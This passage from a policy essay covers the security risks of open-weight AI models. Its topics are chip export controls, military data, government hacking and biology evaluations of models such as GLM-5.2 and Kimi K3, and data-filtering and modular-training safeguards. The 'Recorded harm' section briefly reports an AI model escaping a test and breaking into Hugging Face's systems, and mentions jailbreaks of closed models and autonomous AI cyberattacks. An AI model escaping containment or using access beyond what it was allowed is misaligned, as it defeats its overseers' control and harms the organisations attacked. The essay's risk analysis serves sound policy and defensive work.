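Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, deals with companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*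 (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips sent to five countries where the government fears diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Chip controls slow the training of new models more effectively than they stop armies from running existing ones. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 wanted to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and each chip holds 80. The model therefore just fits on two chips, and 16 chips could run eight copies. A smuggler could carry 16 chips in a van, but not the number needed to train a leading model.

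McFaul and Bresnick reach a similar view for a different reason. They argue that China's best models come from commercial laboratories, so restrictions that slow those laboratories will eventually slow the PLA too. This is persuasive if the controls hold, but it concerns future models, not the ones the PLA already has.

### Who holds military data

Data can also limit what an army does with a downloaded model, because recordings of an enemy's radar, for example, aren't available to download unless someone leaks them. Cheung found that Chinese researchers complained that Llama lacked military knowledge and Chinese text. To make up for this, some collected military dialogue, live operational data and comments from soldiers, and some used classified documents. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* concludes from procurement requests that the PLA wants to generate and combine growing amounts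 of data to speed up its decisions.

As open weights make good models cheap, the differences between armies depend more on private data. The armed forces that have the most sensors, or have fought most recently, hold most of it. Police forces, ministries and the companies that run cameras for them usually hold surveillance data. Chinese police have started to add DeepSeek to video systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds, although the Jamestown Foundation says that most such projects are still pilots and that officers mainly use the model to draft documents. A human rights group with the same weights could not build such a system because it doesn't have the cameras.

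Ukraine holds some of the most valuable battlefield data in the world, including drone footage of its war with Russia, and has moved to let allies train AI models on it. In data-commons terms, this is state property shared with a chosen group. The data is nonrival, so Ukraine keeps everything it shares, and it may get better drones and software in return. An ally that has not fought a war for decades gets examples it could not have collected itself. The footage may help less in a jungle or at sea, where vehicles and backgrounds look different.

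How Ukraine shares the data matters as much as who receives it. If developers train their models on machines that Ukraine controls, as in the Foresight project, Ukraine can watch what they do and stop them, which it could not do if it sent them copies. Ukraine would still need an agreement about the finished weights. If an allied company trained a model to spot tanks and then published it, Russia could download the model, test different camouflage patterns against it as often as it liked, and paint its tanks with whichever worked best.

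A permanent pool among several states would need further rules, for instance on whether a member could use the footage to train surveillance systems for its own police and what would happen to its models if it left the alliance. Allies would also struggle to detect a breach inside another country's classified network.

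## Criminal and terrorist use of open models: the evidence, 2025 to 2026

A criminal gang needs much less than an army does to benefit from a downloaded model, because it doesn't have to connect the model to equipment such as radar, and a badly protected company is a far easier target than an enemy air force. Most of the evidence on whether open models help such groups comes from tests of what the models can do, mainly in hacking and biology. There is less evidence of actual harm, and it is harder to interpret.

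### Hacking tests in July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

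AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited people with some technical background but little knowledge of security, eight were for experts with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

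In the second kind of test, the model had to attack a simulated company network without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and others are further behind.

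AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. The scores also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length network attack (100 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
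| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its own costs may have differed.

The simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Success therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but safeguards barely hindered the tests.

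### Kimi K3 and its successor

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet but well behind the best American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also gives the American average on ExploitBench.

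| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Low reliability matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. At a success rate of one in ten, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But defenders of a real network might detect a failed attempt before one succeeds, and the simulation does not include detection.

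The security company Irregular got a similar result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of problems.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of hacking. Neither institute tested this hypothesis.

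CAISI and AISI switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates what a criminal would gain by choosing a closed model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on a set of three new and better protected networks. The lag was about four months, or five counting to the release of the weights. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July, while open models had become better at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos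 at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance, so the two models are best regarded as equal. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

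### Why the lag gives defenders time

A closed model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them. Suppose a leading closed model released on 1 March can find a serious flaw in the hospital group's records software. The software's maker takes six weeks to find the flaw with the model's help and four weeks to write a repair, and the hospitals take eight weeks to install it, finishing on 5 July. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, on 1 July, criminals have four days to use the flaw. If it appears after seven months, the hospitals will have installed the repair almost three months earlier.

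The lag helps only defenders who can use the closed model. When the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 in June 2026, a software company in Manchester could no longer use it to prepare its defences, while open models were still catching up.

Past lags between closed and open-weight models are a poor guide to the next one. AISI based its estimate on comparisons between a few models, and in July it warned that the estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance suggests that the lag held after those jumps, but that is a single case. Closed models have since jumped again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. Neither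 Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do this. If the old lag held, an open-weight model would do it by the summer of 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The next lag could be shorter if open-model developers learn to copy closed models more effectively, or longer if they run short of chips or decide to withhold their weights. It also depends on the skill and how researchers measure it. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a longer lag. The lag in biology may differ from both.

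### Biology

In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI studied the worst that people might do with them. It adapted gpt-oss for misuse in biology and hacking and compared the result with other open and closed models. This is a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, because people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.

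*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results, including those from a test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. On that test, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. DeepSeek and Moonshot models that people could already download did about as well. The best models scored within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts.

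OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available to people who might misuse them, but released it anyway. Comparable models were already public, so the risk it added beyond that of those models was probably small.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful purposes. Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test.

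These tests measure knowledge, which is only part of what a terrorist needs. Someone who already runs a laboratory might gain a lot from a model's help with troubleshooting, whereas a novice might not know which problem to ask about. Tests also can't prove that a model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help states with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The same doubt is more serious for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it.

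### Recorded harm

Some criminal use of open models, such as making sexual images of children, is well documented. The evidence on hacking is harder to interpret because the best-known cases involve closed or unidentified models.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by an American defence contractor, describes three:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. The attackers had used Claude.
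- In July 2026 an AI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models.
- In August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen does not identify the model.

The second case was an accident, not a crime. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that OpenAI traced the incident mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Only the defenders used an open-weight model. Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records private.

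None of the three cases involved a terrorist group. The cases show that attackers can do serious damage without open weights, which lowers the marginal risk of publishing weights. But they can't show that criminals prefer closed models, because developers look for misuse in closed models. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and 100 download an open one. If the developer catches 20 percent of the first group and the police trace 2 percent of the second, the public record will contain 20 cases with closed models and 2 with open ones, although use was equal.

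Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each method worked on many kinds of request. The models' developers can block these methods once they know about them. In practice, a criminal chooses between a closed model, which may refuse requests and whose developer may report or ban the user, and an open model that is a few months older but carries none of these risks.

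The 2024 claim that open models added little hacking risk was reasonable for the models of that time. It is much harder to defend for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can take over a small simulated network for $42. It is still unclear whether open models have increased the number of successful crimes. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, expects open models to stop far more attacks than they cause. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

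### Whom withholding delays

Commey turned the disagreement about attackers and defenders into a mathematical model. It starts from the point that withholding weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. Three groups want access:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release.
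- Opportunistic attackers have few such routes, and there are more of them when access is easy.
- Defenders include small companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software. They may lack the money or connections to find a substitute.

The important variable is the rate, λ, at which a group finds an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. The chance that a member of the group has one after *t* years is:

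1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's illustrative rates for getting a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so on average the adversaries wait about 1.05 years and the defenders 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would have given everyone the model, so at the one-year mark it would have made a difference to the remaining 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders.

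Withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' abilities than to the adversaries'.

That proviso matters because adversaries can gain more from publishing even when most of them would have had a substitute anyway. Suppose the rates are 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, publishing has added 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68 units of ability, to the adversaries and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers could also change the answer, because publishing gives them nearly the full benefit if hardly any of them would have found a substitute.

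Commey compared four policies using estimates of the harm from misuse, the benefits of access and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. A computer calculated which policy was best under each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish | 31.3% |
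| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for keeping control to 32.3 percent, almost level with publishing with safeguards. Keeping control also did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe. Publishing with safeguards can beat publishing without them because safeguards deter casual attackers, even though skilled users can remove them.

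The second policy works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take an average of two years to install protection and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. A longer head start would hardly help, because adversaries would already have the substitute. Under Commey's main assumptions, including that defenders need five months on average, a four-month head start succeeds about half the time and a seven-month head start about 63 percent of the time.

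Nobody has good figures for the rates in the model, so it is most useful as a list of things to measure. AISI measured how long it takes for a similar open-weight model to follow a closed one. That lag is not on the list, because a spy agency might steal the closed model sooner and a hospital might need another year to use the open one.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026 a major source of substitutes was the next Chinese release, which reached both groups on the same day. The more both groups rely on such releases, the less withholding a model favours one over the other. Attackers may still benefit first, because they can use a new model immediately while defenders have to test and install repairs. In Commey's calculations, publishing immediately is better than giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders put the published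 model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

### Whether restriction moves misuse out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives a different reason not to withhold model weights. It argues that some people who lose access to open models will use unauthorised tools instead, and others will turn to foreign providers that Western regulators can't inspect. If governments offer no supervised alternative, restriction could leave them knowing less about what people do with AI.

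Most of the evidence comes from related subjects. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke up the network. In a 2025 survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how many would do so to get a model's weights or how many would give up.

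The argument also depends on what governments or developers restrict. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model that its developer monitors. If the developer bans them and 40 switch to a downloaded model, the number nobody can observe rises from 0 to 40. Now suppose the 100 had planned to download a new model, but its developer decides not to publish it. If 30 find an equally good model elsewhere and the rest use a weaker one, the number using a model that good unobserved falls from 100 to 30. Displacement is a good reason to be careful about excluding people from monitored services, but a weaker reason to publish weights, because someone running a model on a private computer is already unobserved.

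Gomes is more persuasive about legitimate users, citing research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. People elsewhere would depend on foreign services if they could not download models. Gomes proposes keeping weights available and building checks into the chips that run them. Chips already in use would lack these checks until their owners replaced them.

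### What a developer should do before release

In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers models close to the frontier in dangerous skills and recommends that a developer:

1. Estimate before training how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a danger that tends to grow with the model's size.
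2. Test the worst case by altering the finished model as an attacker might, and give auditors full access to the weights.
3. Compare the results with closed models and other existing tools to find the marginal risk.
4. Consider who could use the model, from ordinary users to teams with the resources of an AI company. A skilled team could remove the safeguards and share the altered version with everyone else.
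5. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
6. Test again if the training data, the model's tools or the release plan changes materially.

A developer can publish a green model with basic precautions. It should hold off on immediately publishing a yellow model and could, for example, give access to vetted researchers or stage the release. It should suspend the release of a red model. An open-weight model should enter the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed model, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw it later.

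This is more demanding than measuring marginal risk alone, because it includes what the model could do after tampering. But the boundaries between the zones depend on the developer's own overall judgement, which also covers how well society could cope, so two companies could test the same model and put it in different zones. Zhang proposes that developers state in advance which attackers a test represents, including their skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. That would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

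Zhipu also has a commercial interest in publishing its models, and its record is mixed. The Next Web reports that it released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. In August 2026, Zhipu gave vetted security partners first access to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills would probably speed up attacks.

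Two weeks may be enough for a first round of tests, but it is a short time to repair software. Under Commey's main assumptions, a head start of that length would protect defenders in only about 9 percent of cases. After publication, the developer's main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which others can undo. The framework therefore favours measures taken before the model exists, above all keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

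## Withholding dangerous data so that weights can be released, 2025 to 2026

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in its weights, where fine-tuning can make it accessible again. A developer can instead remove the subject from the training data, so the model never learns it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

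If withholding dangerous data from training works, a developer could publish a model that is good at medicine and programming but can provide very little information about biological weapons. The developer would have to keep some data private to release the weights safely, whereas many supporters of open source AI want developers to publish both.

### Filtering text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They did not work with real weapons knowledge. They used a set of related but fairly harmless biology topics that researchers treat as a stand-in for it. Their filter had two stages:

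1. A computer searched every training document for terms typical of those topics. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of the terms to cause concern and went straight into the training set.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and judged whether each was really about the topics. A news story that merely mentioned a disease could pass at this stage.

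The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set. Much of that text was probably harmless. Running both stages is more precise, and the second stage used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the biology topics, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. (The standard test was too easy to game for a fair comparison. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess.)

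Next, they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the filtered topics. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid a rival safeguard, had no effect on them. This matters to users such as the hospital group, which could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning a model to read its notes.

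The attack took 17 hours on two advanced chips, which costs about $100 at typical rental prices. Someone who can spend $100 can probably spend $1,000, so computing power is not much of a barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The stand-in documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and actual dangerous material should be harder to assemble. On this view, a filtered model stays safe only as long as attackers can't easily get the data that the developer left out.

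Filtering also fails when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about text on a subject that had been filtered from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is partly reassuring, but a model that can read and combine hundreds of papers could help more than a search engine does. Another method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but did not withstand every attack the team tried.

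These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. A much more capable model might infer some of what a filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke.

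### Filtering genomes

Some AI models are trained on DNA or proteins instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model that can predict and generate DNA sequences, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. ESM3, a protein model, also did worse on viruses after its developers excluded viral proteins.

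*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a gap would last once people could alter the weights. The team built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Test | What the model has to predict | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | The next letters of a viral genome | About 10 million sequences from viruses that infect humans |
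| Effects of mutations | Which mutations help or harm a virus | About 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory measurements |
| Virulence | How deadly a strain is | 369 records of influenza in mice |

Further training on public data restored some of the missing ability. The model soon learned to predict the genome of a virus that was not in the training data if the data included close relatives. When the data included only more distant relatives, its predictions improved only slightly in one case and not at all in another.

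On the mutation test, the correlation between the model's predictions and the laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. A protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses scored about the same. Wei and colleagues got 0.159 without retraining Evo 2, by basing predictions on its internal calculations rather than its normal output. The same method gave a correlation of up to 0.46 for virulence. Wei and colleagues concluded that Evo 2 had probably learned something relevant to viruses from the rest of its data.

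This is good evidence against relying on filtering alone, but weaker evidence of danger, because a correlation of 0.16 is low and the unfiltered model did no better. As a check, Wei and colleagues applied the same method to a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA. The margins they report imply that Llama scored about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on virulence, so more than half of Evo 2's apparent predictive ability may come from patterns that any large model could pick up. Wei and colleagues say their results do not show a real-world threat and that filtering still has some value.

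Filtering probably held up better in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Related viruses have similar genomes, so a model can learn about one virus from the genomes of others, whereas a fact about a laboratory technique may appear in only a few papers. Viral genomes are also free to download, while O'Brien and colleagues expected their attacker to have trouble finding suitable text.

### Knowledge in removable modules

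A vaccine laboratory may need the very knowledge that a filter removes. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both versions from a single training run. The research took place at the AI company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

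1. The developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, its general weights learn as usual. Sometimes one of the modules is also switched on, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
3. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, but the general weights learn from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
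4. After training, the developer can leave the virology module in place for approved users or delete it for everyone else.

In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting the module for a subject reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as never training on it would have. General performance hardly changed. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 versions of the model.

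Developers of real models would also have to work with imperfect labels, because nobody can sort trillions of tokens without mistakes. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, filtering worked badly, because the model learned from the unlabelled virology papers as if they were general text. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 85 percent of its training. The modular model did only as well as an ordinary model after 60 percent. It kept all its modules switched on for unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to have absorbed much of the virology. The 60 percent figure partly reflects general language ability, since much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English.

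The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size, but the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. This absolute level of ability matters more for a decision about release, because an attacker cares about what the model can do.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But the complete version would remain on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it, whereas a developer that filters the training data need not have a complete version at all. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.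 Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so.

### Controlling the data itself

Filtering and modular training do not restrict access to the dangerous data itself. If the data is public, someone else can download it and add it to a published model. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling access to a narrow class of new data before it reaches the open web, while keeping most biological data open. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls after a 2025 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed the safety of their own research.

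The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. In simplified form:

| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data and limits on bulk downloads |
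| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

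The higher levels mostly cover measurements that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. This data takes skilled staff and laboratories to produce, so it is easier to control than a genome that thousands of people have already copied.

A secure research environment would work much like the one NHS England used for Foresight, with approved researchers sending their code to the data instead of taking copies. Researchers could not remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights might contain the same knowledge. The scheme would make general models safer to publish, but some specialised models would stay closed.

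Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) set out the same levels and recommended that governments appoint expert panels.

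### Who should decide

AI developers currently decide mostly for themselves which data to withhold. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous and so make their best guess. A developer knows its own model best, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive models use all available data, so a developer that withholds some can also be at a disadvantage.

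The laboratories that produce the data could control it before anyone copies it, but they have little reason to. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who sits on promotion committees at an American university, notes that these committees reward scientists for publishing code and weights openly. Most committees would give no credit for a carefully restricted release. A small laboratory would have to pay to run the access system for years.

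Scientists have the expertise and have regulated themselves before, but Bloomfield and colleagues object that universities and research funders are too close to the work to judge its risks objectively. Governments can bind everybody, but their record is mixed. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and researchers have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. The deadlines and appeals in the proposal are meant to prevent these problems.

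In July 2026 the US government itself set a restriction in a related area. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that the government considers too dangerous to do anywhere. A funding ban has less effect on a private company that pays for its own experiments, so Bloomfield and colleagues want a law that covers all scientists.

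The scheme resembles a commons in that it has clear boundaries, monitors and a way to settle disputes, which are three of Ostrom's principles. The monitoring is stricter than any used by the fishers she studied. The scheme could include fake records that no honest researcher would need, so that a request for one would raise an alarm. But researchers would not make the rules, and the monitors would not answer to them, so the scheme is closer to state control than to a commons.

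Fishers who overfish lose their own livelihoods, so they have an incentive to set sensible limits. If virologists set limits on data too loosely and a pandemic resulted, most of the victims would be people outside virology. A community that governs itself well can still neglect harm to outsiders. This supports giving a public body the final say on the most dangerous data, although scientists would still need to advise on where to draw the lines. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* accepts that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

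Restricting access may lead to more sharing. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a managed system partly because American biological data is scattered among institutions in incompatible forms. A hospital or company that would never post its data online might let approved researchers use it on a secure machine.

### Vaccines and open science

The most serious objection is that restricting data could slow the response to an outbreak. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that much of the early research might have fallen into the restricted levels.

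Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, and a panel that waited for the pandemic declaration in March would have delayed vaccine researchers by about two months. Restrictions could instead lapse automatically when doctors report a new human disease, unless the panel objects. That would be faster, but any data released in those first weeks would stay public even if the outbreak turned out to be minor.

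Ordinary research would also suffer. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for tracking diseases and drug resistance. A small laboratory in a poor country might find it hard to get accredited, even if it had supplied the samples. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to fund building the secure computing platform and user fees to partly fund running it.

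### Data that is already public

The proposal covers only new data, so it would not have stopped Wei and colleagues, who restored some of Evo 2's missing ability with data that was already public. The controls would matter more as new data accumulated: if the amount of useful data doubled every two years, three quarters of it would be new after four years. But if existing genomes are enough to train a dangerous model, controls on new measurements will achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genomes alone to predict how well a virus will grow, and that the levels in their proposal would need revision if this approach keeps improving.

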